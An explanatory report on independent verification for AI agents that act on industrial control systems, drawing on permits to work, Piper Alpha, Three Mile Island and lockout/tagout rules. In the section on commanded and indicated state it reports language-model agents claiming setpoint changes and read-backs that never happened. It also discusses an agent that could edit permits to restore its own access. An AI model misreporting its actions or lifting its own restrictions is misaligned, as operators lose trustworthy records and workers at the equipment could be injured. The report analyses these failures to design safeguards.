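# Independent Verification for AI Agents Acting on Industrial Control Systems

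## What AI agents do on control systems and what counts as verification

Operational technology (OT) comprises the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run physical processes in refineries, water works, power stations and factories. Industrial control systems form its core. The equipment they control can crush, burn or electrocute workers, and industry has long had rules for proving that a machine is safe before anyone starts it or reaches inside. Under these rules, someone signs a permit, locks a switch, tests that a cable is dead, or asks a colleague to check the work.

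Those rules assumed that whoever acts is a person, which by 2026 is no longer always true. An AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, can read a plant's instruments, change its settings and write the programs its controllers run. Whether the old rules can govern such software, and where somebody still has to check the machine in person, depends on how a control system works and what a check is meant to establish.

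### How a control system works

In a water tank that should stay half full, a sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, usually a programmable logic controller (PLC) or, in large process plants, a distributed control system. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, the value the operators have chosen, and opens or closes the inlet valve to bring the level to that value. It repeats this automatically. Operators in a control room watch the level, the valve and the pumps on screens, and engineers call each of these named points a tag. The operators can also change a setpoint or start a pump from these screens.

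A separate safety instrumented system has its own sensor, logic and valve. If the water nears the rim, this system cuts off the inflow regardless of what the ordinary controller is doing. Engineers keep the two systems apart so that one fault or bad setpoint cannot both cause an overflow and disable the protection against it. Standards grade how reliably such a safety function must work, from safety integrity level 1 up to level 4.

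The Purdue Model, the usual map of an industrial site, sorts equipment by its distance from the physical process. Sensors and valves are at Level 0, controllers at Level 1, and the operator screens for a single process at Level 2. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. The cyber security agencies of the United States (CISA) and Australia (ASD's ACSC) wrote in joint guidance in December 2025 that predictive machine-learning models are typically found at Levels 0 to 3 and large language models at Levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data exported from the plant. Some work from 2026 has already placed language models at lower levels.

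### What agents do there in 2026

Two different technologies are called AI here. A learned optimiser is a model trained on plant data or simulations. It takes a fixed set of measurements and returns a fixed kind of answer, such as the best temperature for a distillation column. A language-model agent reads and writes text, plans, and calls software tools, and it may attempt anything those tools can do. An engineer can at least run an optimiser across the range of its inputs and check its outputs, but nobody can list in advance all the requests a language-model agent might write. The agent also writes an account of what it has done, and that account may be wrong.

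Evonik Oxeno, a chemicals business, uses a learned optimiser called COMPAS at its sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Evonik said in November 2026 that its engineers had simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. In the production of 1-butene, a raw material that takes a lot of energy to separate from similar molecules, operators see a recommended way of running the plant on a dashboard and decide whether to follow it. The company reports that steam consumption fell by around six per cent in the first applications. In September 2026 ControlRooms, a firm in Austin, Texas, launched four AI agents that look for departures from a plant's normal pattern before the conventional alarms go off and advise frontline teams on how to deal with them, according to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic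 Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*.

On 9 June, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a control-room platform that makes "automated decisions" as well as recommendations, with agents acting on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. The petrochemical producer Borouge hosted the live proof of concept at its Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi and announced its completion in January (*Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility*, 2026). Honeywell planned to put the platform on sale in the third quarter. The only performance figure in the June announcement is that, in several pilots, the platform made predictions an average of five to ten minutes before alarm incidents. In that announcement, Honeywell gives no figure for how often the agents acted without an operator or how often they were wrong, and does not specify whether a language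 model makes the decisions.

For language-model agents that change setpoints, the better evidence comes from research. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) gave such agents write access to a real air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, which dries air for a test chamber using commercial equipment and an ordinary PLC. In each of 14 runs, the agent had permission to change a single setpoint and was asked either to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber or to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C. A separate layer of fixed code checked every command against limits before writing it to the controller. The agents brought the air into the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Of these, 15 named a setpoint the agent had no permission to change, and the other ten asked for too large a change, nearly always because the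 agent had used up its total allowance. Without the layer, those 25 commands would have gone to the controller. The experiment's design partly explains the refusals, because the agents weren't told which setpoint they could change or what the limits were, and had to find out by having commands refused.

Other agents write the controller's program rather than act on the running plant, and these include commercial products as well as research systems. *SemaPLC* (2026), which presents a research agent whose PLC code must pass verification steps, cites AI engineering tools from Siemens and from CODESYS, a maker of controller software. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026), which describes an agent that accounts for the particular plant as it programs, also lists a copilot from B&R Automation. Checking code poses its own difficulty because a wrong line can sit in a controller for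 months until the condition that triggers it occurs. Researchers are also trying language-model agents on fault recovery, as in *From Detection to Action* (2026).

The clearest case of an agent deciding whether to interrupt a live process comes from intrusion response, the defence of a plant's network against an attacker who has already got in, though so far only in emulation. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) built a software replica of a small industrial network at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. They ran attacks on it for 14 days and used the recorded traffic to train a defending agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error against a score. The agent is not a language model. Every 30 seconds it receives six counts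 of data packets crossing parts of the network and picks one of seven actions: do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target, renews its credentials and changes its network address, and it can temporarily interrupt the process.

What this agent learns depends on the penalties in its score. It loses 10 points in every period that a tank process is corrupted by the attacker, and 3 points for resetting a process. Once the chance of corruption passes 30 per cent, a reset is therefore expected to save more points than it loses within a single period, since 0.3 × 10 = 3. The best version of the agent, which keeps 500 running guesses about the state of the network, scored nearly as well as an agent that could see everything. However, Pogorelec (2026) pointed out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*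 that the agent updates its guesses using a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real defender may not have.

None of the six inputs measures the water, which is a more serious gap for anyone standing next to the tank. The score penalizes a reboot by 3 whether the tank is idle or filling, and whether or not somebody is working beside it. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety, and they plan to add safety constraints when they move to an industrial testbed.

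### Commanded, indicated and physical state

A machine's commanded, indicated and physical states can differ. The commanded state is what a person or program told the machine to do. The indicated state is what the instruments show it did. The physical state is what it actually did. A valve can be open, for example, even if it was ordered to close and the screen shows it closed.

This difference was central to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure, opened as it should when the pressure rose but failed to close when the pressure fell. Reactor coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. The commanded and indicated states were closed, but the physical state was open. The light on the control-room panel showed only that the system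 had sent the signal to close the valve, so it would have indicated a closed valve whether or not the valve had closed. The operators believed the light and, as the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found, did not heed other indications that something was wrong.

The operators had other indications, but these were poorly organized. More than a hundred alarms went off in the early stages, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Meanwhile, a safety system had started automatically and was pumping replacement water into the reactor. The operators feared that the pressurizer was filling up completely, so they cut that flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the water level fell until much of the core was uncovered. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped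 damage, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had left the pumps alone. The false indication hid a fault and also helped lead competent people to undo the automatic protection that was working. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) counts the missing position indicator among the root causes of the accident and holds that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy for one.

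An AI agent that works from tags is in much the same position as those operators. If a tag shows a valve as closed only because the close command was sent, the agent cannot tell from that tag whether the valve is actually closed, however carefully it reasons. The Korean air-handling plant has milder versions of this problem. One dew-point sensor in the chamber reads high, so its readings are not used to judge the plant, and a status flag can show normal operation while the drying unit runs an abnormal cycle. The plant also takes time to respond to a new setpoint. After writing one, the safety layer reads it back, which confirms only that the controller holds the new value. In the four successful temperature runs, the chamber took about an hour to reach the target band.

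Language-model agents can also misreport their own actions. Joo and Kim found that in at least four of the 14 runs, the agents' responses described setpoint changes that had never happened. In one run, an agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while its responses described five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant. Between 24 and 68 per cent of the factual claims that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 made in a run were unsupported by the evidence it had, compared with 4 to 19 per cent for the closed model gpt-5.6-sol, which took fresh readings at every turn. Better models and better habits evidently help, but an agent's own report cannot serve as proof even of the commanded state, let alone the physical one, so a plant needs a record of commands that the agent does not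 write.

### Independent verification

Independent verification is a check made by a person or device that does not share the information, reasoning or likely faults of the person or system being checked. A second operator reading the same panel light at Three Mile Island would have had the same false information as the first. A second copy of a language model may repeat the first one's mistake in reasoning even when it gets its data from elsewhere, and two sensors on the same pipe connection can block together. Independence can also easily be lost by accident. Joo and Kim used a second AI model to check how the first had scored the trials, then discovered that the checker had had access to their notes. They had to repeat the check with another model, in isolation. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training plant staff to test an AI system's output against alternative sources, such as vibration,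 temperature or voltage readings and the human senses.

A check can verify the state of the equipment, the agent's request, or the design of the system in which the agent works. A hypothetical example shows how much these differ.

Suppose a chemical plant cools a reactor with water from pump A and keeps an identical pump B on standby. An AI agent monitors the cooling circuit and can start and stop both pumps. One night the flow from pump A begins to fall, and the agent prepares to start pump B. Pump B's last command was to stop, the screen shows it as stopped and available, and its shaft is not turning, so the commanded, indicated and physical states all agree. But earlier that evening a fitter took the guard off pump B to replace a leaking seal, and no tag in the control system records whether she is still working on it. If she is, the start command will turn the shaft under her hands.

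Holding back also has a downside. If pump A fails and nothing replaces it, the cooling flow drops and the separate safety system shuts the reactor down. The plant loses some days of production, but nobody is injured provided the safety system works.

Someone verifies the state of the equipment by going to pump B and checking whether the guard is on, whether the area is clear, and whether anyone has cut off and locked the motor's power supply. A person in the control room or a pre-execution check (a fixed software test between the agent and the controller) verifies the request by comparing the start command with the jobs in progress and rejecting it if any job names pump B. Long before that night, an engineer who had no part in building the system verifies the design. The engineer checks whether any command from the agent could reach the motor while the fitter's lock is on the switch, and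 whether the reactor would still shut down safely if every action the agent took were wrong.

Passing one of these checks does not guarantee passing the others. A request may match a record that is out of date because the fitter signed off the job and then went back for a forgotten spanner. A visit to the pump shows only the conditions at that time, and the fitter may return ten minutes later. An engineer can approve a design with a switch that blocks every remote start, and a maintenance crew can wire around the switch the following week.

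## Permits to work: who may start a job, and when

The agent in the pump example did not know whether the fitter was still working on pump B. Most hazardous plants record this in a permit to work, a formal document that authorises named people to do a defined job for a set time under stated precautions. The people who operate the equipment issue the permit to the people who will repair it. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains how to run such a system in its guidance HSG250. HSE wrote HSG250 for petroleum and chemical companies, but describes it in *Why are permit to work systems important?* as key guidance for every industry that uses permits.

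### The life of a permit

The table applies the HSG250 scheme to the fitter's job of replacing a leaking seal on pump B. The issuer is the senior operator on shift and the holder is the fitter in charge, though companies use many titles for both roles.

| Step | Who acts or signs | What they do or confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Maintenance supervisor | Describes the job, the place and the exact equipment |
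| Hazard assessment | Supervisor and issuer, with a specialist such as a gas tester if needed | List the hazards and the precautions against them |
| Isolation | A person authorised to isolate equipment | Confirms that the motor has no power and the pipe valves are shut |
| Issue | Issuer, then holder | The issuer confirms the precautions and sets an end time; the holder confirms that she understands them and has told her crew |
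| Display | Issuer and holder | Put copies at the pump and in the control room |
| Shift handover | Incoming issuer and incoming holder | Confirm that the pump is still safe to work on and set a new end time |
| Suspension | Holder and issuer | Record that the job is unfinished and how the crew left the pump |
| Hand-back | Holder, then issuer | The holder confirms that the work is complete; the issuer confirms that the pump is ready for testing |
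| Cancellation | Issuer | Confirms that the pump has passed its tests and is back in service |

The issuer and the holder are different people because each knows things the other does not. The fitter knows how to change a seal and what can go wrong in the process. The operator knows that the pump is on standby for a reactor, that another crew wants to drain a line nearby, and that an automatic system may try to start the motor. The fitter also has a reason to get on with the job, and people are poor at spotting gaps in their own precautions. Some companies make the separation an explicit rule. Under Microsoft's *Hot work safety program*, for instance, whoever authorises welding or cutting cannot also do the work.

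Duties under a permit continue after everyone has signed it. Queensland Hydro, an Australian hydropower company, requires the leader of a work party to remain on site while the permit is active, keep a copy accessible and report any change in the work's scope immediately (*Permit to Work Procedure*, 2025). The leader suspends the permit in an emergency and, after an interruption, goes through the permit and its precautions again before anyone resumes work.

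A suspended job needs particular care because the work is unfinished and nobody is there. A pump with no guard and a partly fitted seal can look idle and available from the control room. HSG250 therefore advises plants to keep suspended permits on the register, with a note of the equipment's condition, and to restart work only when the issuer has verified that it is safe. Issuers also need time for these checks. HSE warns of permits piling up at the start of a shift and recommends spreading the work out or providing more authorisers at busy times.

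The United States has no single federal rule for all permits to work, but it requires them for particular kinds of job, including hot work (welding, cutting and other jobs that produce flames or sparks). *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119), a rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires employers to issue a permit for hot work on or near a process containing dangerous quantities of certain chemicals. The permit must give the authorised dates, identify the object the crew will work on and document that fire precautions were in place before the work began. OSHA requires employers to keep the permit only until the job is finished, but the Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Risk Management Program* (2024), requires them to keep it for three years afterwards, which lets auditors examine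 it later.

The fire precautions come from a separate welding rule, 29 CFR 1910.252. According to the summary in J. J. Keller's *Hot work*, the rule requires management to designate someone to authorise welding outside the areas set aside for it. That person must inspect the area before work starts.

Changing a seal with spanners is not hot work, so the hot-work paragraph would not require a plant to give the fitter a permit. For jobs such as opening process equipment, OSHA requires "safe work practices" but lets the employer decide what form they take. A permit is one common way to meet that requirement.

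### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, operated by Occidental. On the night of 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed it and killed 167 people, two of them rescuers. The platform's permit system included most of the steps above, at least on paper.

Two pumps, A and B, injected condensate, a liquid that is mostly propane, into the oil that the platform sent ashore. Pump B was running, and pump A, the standby, was under maintenance, so the letters are reversed from the cooling example.

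Pump A had two permits, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case history* (2005), a summary of the public inquiry. One covered a repair to the pump, and the other covered its pressure relief valve, which a crew had taken away for testing. The crew could not refit the valve before the end of the shift, so a loosely fitted metal disc, called a blind flange, covered the open pipe overnight. The supervisor suspended the valve permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operations staff. At the handover, the two shifts discussed the pump but not the valve, and nobody had mentioned the valve in the control-room or maintenance logs.

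At about 21:45 pump B stopped and the operators could not restart it. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* recounts that liquid was building up in the process vessels and threatened to shut down the whole platform. The night shift knew that pump A was out of service, but they also knew that its repair had not begun, and they found the permit for the repair. Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, judge that it was not unreasonable to consider restarting pump A, given that information.

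The valve permit carried a warning not to start the pump. Accounts differ on where it was that evening. Lloyd's Market Association's *Piper Alpha* (2020) places it in the main control room, while Macleod and Richardson write that the platform displayed suspended permits in the safety office, where staff filed them by trade rather than by location. Neither permit referred to the other, so finding the repair permit gave the operators no reason to look for a second one. Visiting pump A might not have helped either, because the relief valve's normal position was one floor up, about 8 metres above the pump and 15 metres to the side.

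The inquiry concluded that the operators most likely brought pump A back into service and that condensate escaped through the flange. As little as 30 kilograms, released over 30 seconds, could account for the first explosion at about 22:00. Fire then broke open the gas pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to other platforms. This account is a reconstruction because most of the physical evidence sank.

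Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that staff did not comply with it, that they were not adequately trained, and that nobody monitored it. Occidental's procedure required maintenance and operations staff to meet, inspect the work site and sign off each permit together, but the inquiry found that it was "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded". Operations staff were busy with their own handover, so maintenance staff signed the permit and left it on a desk. Signatures and gas-test results were often missing, and operations staff often suspended or closed permits without looking at the job.

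The Center for Chemical Process Safety adds that the lead safety operator monitored the system and reported no problems, which managers took to mean that there were none. They'd had warnings from a September 1987 accident that killed a rigger on the platform and exposed weaknesses in both the permits and the handovers, and from a senior maintenance technician who raised concerns about the permits at a company meeting earlier in 1988.

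The precautions for another job made the fire harder to fight. Staff had switched the fire pumps to manual so that they would not start automatically and suck in divers working under the platform. After the explosion, nobody could get through the smoke and flames to start the pumps. A permit issuer who considers only the people doing the job can remove a protection that everyone else depends on.

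### Electronic permits and the use of AI

An electronic permit system keeps all permits in one database, which could have shown the night shift both permits for pump A. *ISMS-CR* (2026) describes one designed for a workshop of India's Central Railway. A maintenance engineer requests a permit for one of six types of work, such as hot work or entry into a confined space. The software moves and stores the permit, but people still make the decisions. The safety officer and the person in charge of the area review each request and sign digitally. If the job needs a gas test, the system also records the tester's entry. Each permit has its own QR code and an audit trail from request to closure.

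A database would not have fixed Piper Alpha's other problem, that people signed permits without looking. It could make this easier, because an issuer can approve an electronic permit from any desk. Under HSG250, a plant should be certain before introducing electronic permits that nobody can issue one remotely without a site visit. It should also ensure that nobody can alter an issued permit without telling everyone concerned, that staff can print a copy for the job site, and that they assess each job instead of pasting in text from an old permit. HSE also advises plants to assess the risks of changing over from paper and to train staff in the permit process as well as the software.

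One use of AI is to find conflicts between jobs. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers gives the example of one crew draining flammable liquid while another welds in the same area, and recommends grouping the active permits for each area in one place (*Simultaneous Operations (SIMOPS)*). Ordinary software can find such conflicts by comparing places and times. Wolters Kluwer's *Integrated Simultaneous Operations Feature* adds warnings of rising risk "based on predictive analysis" and advice to employees on how to respond, but the issuing authority still has to assess each potential conflict. AI might be more useful for the harder task of recognising that two jobs affect each other although their permits name different equipment in different places, as with the valve and pump on Piper Alpha.

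AI can also draft or review the permit itself. In at least one offshore system, a language model suggests changes to a permit while a second AI layer searches past permits and incident records for similar jobs. *PermitGPT* (2026) applies a similar idea to city construction permits, which are a different kind of document. It takes a project description and lists likely hazards, necessary permits and effects on the community for inspectors or municipal staff to review. It is meant to support their decisions because, as the paper acknowledges, generative models sometimes give incomplete or overly general answers.

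An incomplete permit is dangerous because it can look finished. Safety slides from Michigan Tech, dated August 2026, warn of drafts that are "80% correct" but lack the precautions that keep people alive, and of overstretched reviewers who "edit for style" instead of checking each step against the site. The 80 per cent figure seems to be a rule of thumb, not a measurement. No company or researcher appears to have published an error rate for AI-drafted permits in operating plants, or for the people who review them. A plant could measure both by deleting one precaution from each of a few hundred of its old permits, then counting how many the software restores and how many of the remaining gaps the issuers notice.

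### Giving the agent its own permit

HSG250 and the OSHA rule do not cover an AI agent that can start a pump. A plant could require the agent to have its own permit for each job, or it could remove the agent's access to equipment while a person holds a permit to work on it.

If the agent needs its own permit, it must ask the shift supervisor for permission to start pump B during a stated period. Without that permission, the pre-execution check blocks the start command. The supervisor looks for other permits on pump B and refuses if the fitter's is still open. If the fitter has handed the pump back, the supervisor has someone check it before signing the agent's permit. This is stricter than the usual rule for human operators, who can normally start a standby pump without a permit because it is part of running the plant. Getting a permit is also slow, and the reactor may shut down while the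 agent waits.

Such a permit would have to cover a whole job rather than a single command. The agents in Joo and Kim's air-handling plant sent dozens of commands, and few supervisors would review that many forms carefully before signing them. The limits on those agents already resembled a permit, but under a proper permit the agent would receive its terms in advance.

If the agent's permit expires at 02:00 and the flow from pump A begins to fall ten minutes later, the software must refuse the start, and the agent has to apply again. As before, the likely result is lost production. Plants will be tempted to avoid this by issuing permits that last a month, even though a signature from a month ago doesn't show where the fitter is tonight.

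The agent keeps working after a shift change, when the day supervisor who issued its permit has gone home. A permit signed at 17:00 is based on what that supervisor knew then, so the night supervisor should check the pump's status and either renew the permit or let it lapse.

Suppose the fitter's permit names pump A by mistake, but she is working on pump B. The supervisor searches for permits on pump B, finds none and authorises the agent to start it. Because the records are consistent with each other, only a visit to pump B would show that she is working there.

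### Letting open permits withdraw access

Under the alternative, the agent can operate the pumps until someone opens a permit. When the supervisor issues the fitter's permit for pump B, the permit system blocks the agent from writing to that pump but still lets it read the pump's instruments. This protection works even if the agent forgets to ask. The agent also learns in advance that it has no standby pump, so it can call an operator as soon as the flow from pump A starts to fall.

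Engineers first have to work out which commands could turn pump B's shaft. If the controller starts the standby pump automatically whenever pump A stops, an agent with no access to pump B can still start it by stopping pump A. Someone must therefore disable the automatic start as well as block the agent's commands to pump B. At Piper Alpha, likewise, a system that matched permits to equipment by name would not have linked the relief valve to pump A. The repair permit would have blocked pump A, but only until the operators closed that permit to return the pump to service.

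The agent's permission should end when its own permit expires, but the fitter's protection should continue after hers expires, because she may be running half an hour late with her hands in the pump. Her overdue permit should keep the block in place and alert the supervisor. The agent should get its access back only after hand-back, testing and cancellation.

The same applies if she suspends the job at the end of her shift. A system that counted only active permits would give pump B back to the agent just as the people who knew about the missing seal were leaving the site, so a suspended permit must block the agent too.

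A permit for the wrong pump does more harm here. If the fitter's permit names pump A, which is running, the system stops the agent from adjusting that pump but lets it start the one she is repairing. Software could catch this mistake by rejecting a permit to replace the seal on a running pump, but not if both pumps were stopped. In that case, the issuer and the fitter need to stand at the pump and either compare the number on its plate with the number on the permit or scan a code fixed to the pump.

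Whichever arrangement a plant chooses, the agent must not be able to edit permits, or it could cancel the fitter's permit and restore its own access. If the connection to the permit system fails, the software should keep the existing blocks and refuse to start any more equipment until the connection returns.

A plant can both withdraw the agent's access during maintenance and require a separate permit for some of the agent's jobs. Withdrawing access seems better for everyday operation, because it causes little disruption when nobody is doing maintenance and nobody has to sign a permit in the middle of the night. A separate permit makes more sense for infrequent jobs with lasting effects, such as loading a new program into a controller.

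### Who can sign, and what a signature cannot do

No regulator appears to have authorised software to issue or hold a permit to work, although the rules seldom address the question directly. OSHA makes the employer responsible for issuing a hot-work permit and does not mention software, so an employer could presumably let a program fill in the form. But OSHA's welding rule still requires a designated individual to inspect the area. In Britain, HSG250 also calls for a site visit, though it is guidance rather than law. An agent could gather gas readings and list nearby jobs for the issuer, who would still have to inspect the site.

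Software is even less suited to the role of permit holder. A holder confirms that she understands the hazards and has explained them to her crew, and at Queensland Hydro the leader of the work party must stay at the site. A permit for an agent would in effect be a limited software authorisation, and a named person would have to answer for what the agent did with it.

Even a correct permit is only a record and cannot physically stop anyone from starting a machine. To bring Piper Alpha's pump A back, the operators needed to restore its electrical power, reconnect the air supply to its valves and press buttons on a panel beside it, and a warning on a permit could not prevent any of those steps. Withdrawing an agent's write access stops only that agent's commands. An operator at a local panel, a faulty controller or another program with its own connection could still start the motor. The fitter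 therefore needs the motor's power supply cut off and the switch secured with her own lock, which normally only she may remove.

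## Lockout and tagout: isolation that software cannot undo

Lockout means cutting off a machine's energy with a switch or valve, then locking that switch or valve so that nobody can restore the energy until the lock is removed. In tagout, a warning label replaces the lock. (This kind of tag is unrelated to the named points in a control system.) American factories and chemical plants follow OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, 29 CFR 1910.147, which dates from 1989. It applies when someone services a machine that could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. It does not cover construction, agriculture, oil and gas well drilling, or electric utilities' generating plants.

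The rule requires six steps in this order: preparation, shutdown, isolation, locking or tagging, release of stored energy, and verification. If the fitter in the pump example had followed them before she removed the guard, the agent's start command could not have turned the shaft.

### The six steps at pump B

Before anyone touches a switch, the fitter must know what kinds of energy could reach pump B, how much of each, and how to control them. Besides the electricity supply, pump A is driving water round the same circuit, and some of it could flow backwards through pump B and spin the shaft even with the motor dead. The casing also holds water that may be hot and under pressure. An AI agent could list these energy sources from the piping drawings and point out a pipe that the written procedure omits. Drawings go out of date, though, so someone would still have to trace the pipes.

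Shutdown is part of normal operation, and the agent can do it. The rule requires an orderly shutdown because stopping a machine abruptly can create new hazards. Pump B is already idle. If it had been running, the agent could have brought pump A up to full flow before stopping pump B.

Isolation and locking need someone at the equipment. The fitter opens the disconnect switch, which breaks the supply to the motor, and closes the valves on either side of the pump. She locks all three. If a switch or valve has nowhere to attach a lock, the employer uses a tag. Otherwise, the employer may use a tag only after showing that it protects people as well as a lock would. That is hard to show, because a tag doesn't hold the switch or valve in place, and OSHA requires employers to teach staff that tags "may evoke a false sense of security".

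Next she drains the casing to release the pressure. If pressure could build up again, perhaps because one of the valves leaks, she has to keep verifying the isolation until the job is finished or the danger has passed. An agent could help by watching a pressure gauge for hours without losing attention, provided the gauge is between the two closed valves.

Finally, she verifies that the isolation has worked. For a seal replacement the usual method is to stand clear, press the start button and see that nothing moves. (An electrician who will touch the conductors comes under separate electrical rules and needs a measurement as well.)

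A plant with an agent can easily get this test wrong. Suppose the fitter asks the control room to try a start, and the control room passes the request to the agent. Her permit is open, so the permit system refuses the command before it reaches the motor's starter. The pump stays still, and the test appears to succeed even if she has opened the wrong switch. The test is valid only if the start signal reaches the starter, which is a good reason to use a button wired directly to it.

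When the seal is in place, she checks that the pump is intact, that nobody has left tools in it and that everyone is clear. She then removes her locks, and she or her employer tells the people who work with the pump that the locks are off before anyone starts it. The rule requires this notice only for employees, but the agent also operates the pump, so it needs the notice too.

A test run partway through the job is more dangerous. To see which way the shaft turns, the fitter has to clear the area, take off her locks and restore the power, then isolate and lock everything again before she goes back to work. While the locks are off, only the permit system's block prevents the agent from starting the motor, and it should allow only the start she has asked for.

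### The person at risk holds the key

Under OSHA's rule, only an "authorized employee" may apply the locks and verify the isolation. OSHA defines the term as a person who locks out a machine to service it. An AI agent does not qualify because it is neither a person nor an employee. A supervisor who does not work on the pump does not qualify either.

The rule does not give reasons for this choice, but they are fairly clear. The fitter knows where her hands will go, so she knows which movements are dangerous, and she is the one who will be hurt if the isolation is wrong. A remote operator, human or software, has to rely on a description of the job and has much less to lose.

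The fitter checks her own work, but trying to start the machine makes the check partly independent because it gives her new information from the machine itself. If she opened the wrong switch, the motor can still start, even if she believes she has isolated it. The rule does not require a second person to check each job, but at least once a year, an authorized employee who does not use a given procedure must inspect how others follow it.

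Each lock identifies the person who applied it, and normally only that person may remove it. If she has gone home with the key, the employer may remove the lock under a written procedure, after verifying that she is not at the facility and making all reasonable efforts to contact her. The employer must also make sure she knows the lock has been removed before she resumes work there. Software could search the gate records and call her phone, but a gate record shows only that someone used her badge. If she is still on site, removing the lock would take away her only physical protection.

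For a larger crew, plants often lock the switches and valves once, put the keys in a lockbox, and have each worker put a personal lock on the box. Nobody can reach the keys until every worker has removed their lock. One authorized employee has primary responsibility for the group and must be able to tell who is still exposed. On a job with several crews, another authorized employee coordinates them.

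OSHA has rejected the argument that a central operator can control the isolation on behalf of every worker. J. J. Keller reprints a letter about the parallel rule for power generation, in which OSHA says that a group procedure must account for each authorized employee and give each one control over the isolation, even when the provisions for a system operator apply. An AI agent in the control room would be in much the same position as the system operator and would have even less claim to hold the lock.

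### Why a controller is not an isolating device

The fitter's lock protects only as well as the device it holds. The rule defines an energy isolating device as "a mechanical device that physically prevents the transmission or release of energy". Disconnect switches, manually operated circuit breakers, line valves and solid blocks qualify, but push buttons, selector switches and other parts of a control circuit do not.

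A motor like pump B's has two circuits. The power circuit carries the heavy current that turns the shaft. The control circuit carries a small current that opens or closes the power circuit, usually by means of a contactor, a switch that an electromagnet pulls shut. When the agent requests a start, the PLC energises the electromagnet, the contactor closes and the motor runs. A stop command opens the contactor. The disconnect switch is also in the power circuit, and the fitter separates its contacts by hand. While it is open, the PLC can still close the contactor, but the motor will not turn.

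Most buttons on a machine belong to the control circuit. J. J. Keller's *Power buttons not energy isolating devices* warns that, for this reason, turning off a power switch or hitting an emergency stop does not normally count as lockout. An employer asked OSHA about fitting a bracket so workers could lock the power switch in the off position. OSHA replied that this might be acceptable, but only if the switch was itself an isolating device.

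OSHA (2008) applied the same reasoning to a PLC in a letter of 25 January to an attorney at Wrigley. Wrigley's design used two contactors in series. For minor servicing, the PLC opened both, cutting power to every part of the machine an operator might touch. Wrigley asked whether this gave effective protection. OSHA answered that the PLC system was not an energy isolating device and that the lockout rule prohibited relying on it. The agency presumes such a system is ineffective against component failure, program errors, magnetic interference, electrical surges, and improper use or maintenance.

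The two contactors deal with only part of that list. Suppose, with invented figures, that a contactor's contacts weld shut on one job in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both will weld on only one job in a million. But if the PLC's program also wrongly closes both contactors on one job in 10,000, the overall risk is about one in 10,000, and adding a third or fourth contactor would barely change it. A bad command from an AI agent is the same kind of failure, because contactors that are working correctly will carry it out.

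OSHA allowed Wrigley one possible exception. The lockout rule exempts minor servicing during normal production if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to using the machine, and if other measures protect people effectively. Clearing the same small jam several times a shift might qualify. A PLC system may provide the protection for such jobs, but the employer must first use a system hazard analysis, a study of how the whole arrangement could fail on that particular equipment, to show that it works. The fitter's job would not qualify, because replacing a leaking seal is a repair done while the pump is out of service.

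The letter interprets the rule and cannot create new duties. It predates AI agents by many years, but its reasoning still applies to them. An agent that acts through a PLC can stop a motor, and other software can stop the agent from restarting it, but neither counts as isolation. A better AI model would not change this, because the rule concerns the type of device that holds back the energy, not the quality of the commands.

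The same rule makes the agent easier to assess, because it cannot close a padlocked, hand-operated switch however it reasons, even if an attacker has taken it over. This advantage disappears if the device has a powered actuator. A line valve counts as an isolating device, but many have electric or pneumatic actuators that a controller can operate. Locking the handwheel may not stop the actuator, so the fitter must also isolate the actuator's supply or lock the valve itself in place. A tag on such a valve would not stop an agent, which would have no way of seeing it.

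### Locking a machine from a distance

The main switch for a long mine conveyor may be in a substation far from the roller that needs replacing, and workers who have to walk there for every small job will be tempted to skip the walk. A remote isolation system puts a lockable station next to the machine. The worker turns the station's switch to off and locks it, and a control circuit opens the power contacts elsewhere.

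The lock therefore holds a small switch, and the worker depends on electronics for the rest of the isolation. In a well-designed system, monitoring circuits confirm that the power contacts have opened, and a second set of contacts cuts the power if the first set fails. That confirmation is better evidence than the light at Three Mile Island, which showed only that a command had been sent. But it doesn't show whether a sloping conveyor belt could roll backwards under its load, or whether the station belongs to the right conveyor.

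OSHA (2007) considered one of these systems, ElectroGuard, at the request of its maker, Rockwell Automation. ElectroGuard used a Remote Lockout Station to cut off electrical, hydraulic and pneumatic energy. Rockwell argued that it met the National Electrical Code and two other recognised standards. OSHA still refused to treat it as an isolating device because it worked through control circuits, but thought it would probably be acceptable for minor servicing. Rockwell could apply for a variance, which is permission to use a different method that protects workers equally well. OSHA's letter does not cover American mines, which the Mine Safety and Health Administration regulates.

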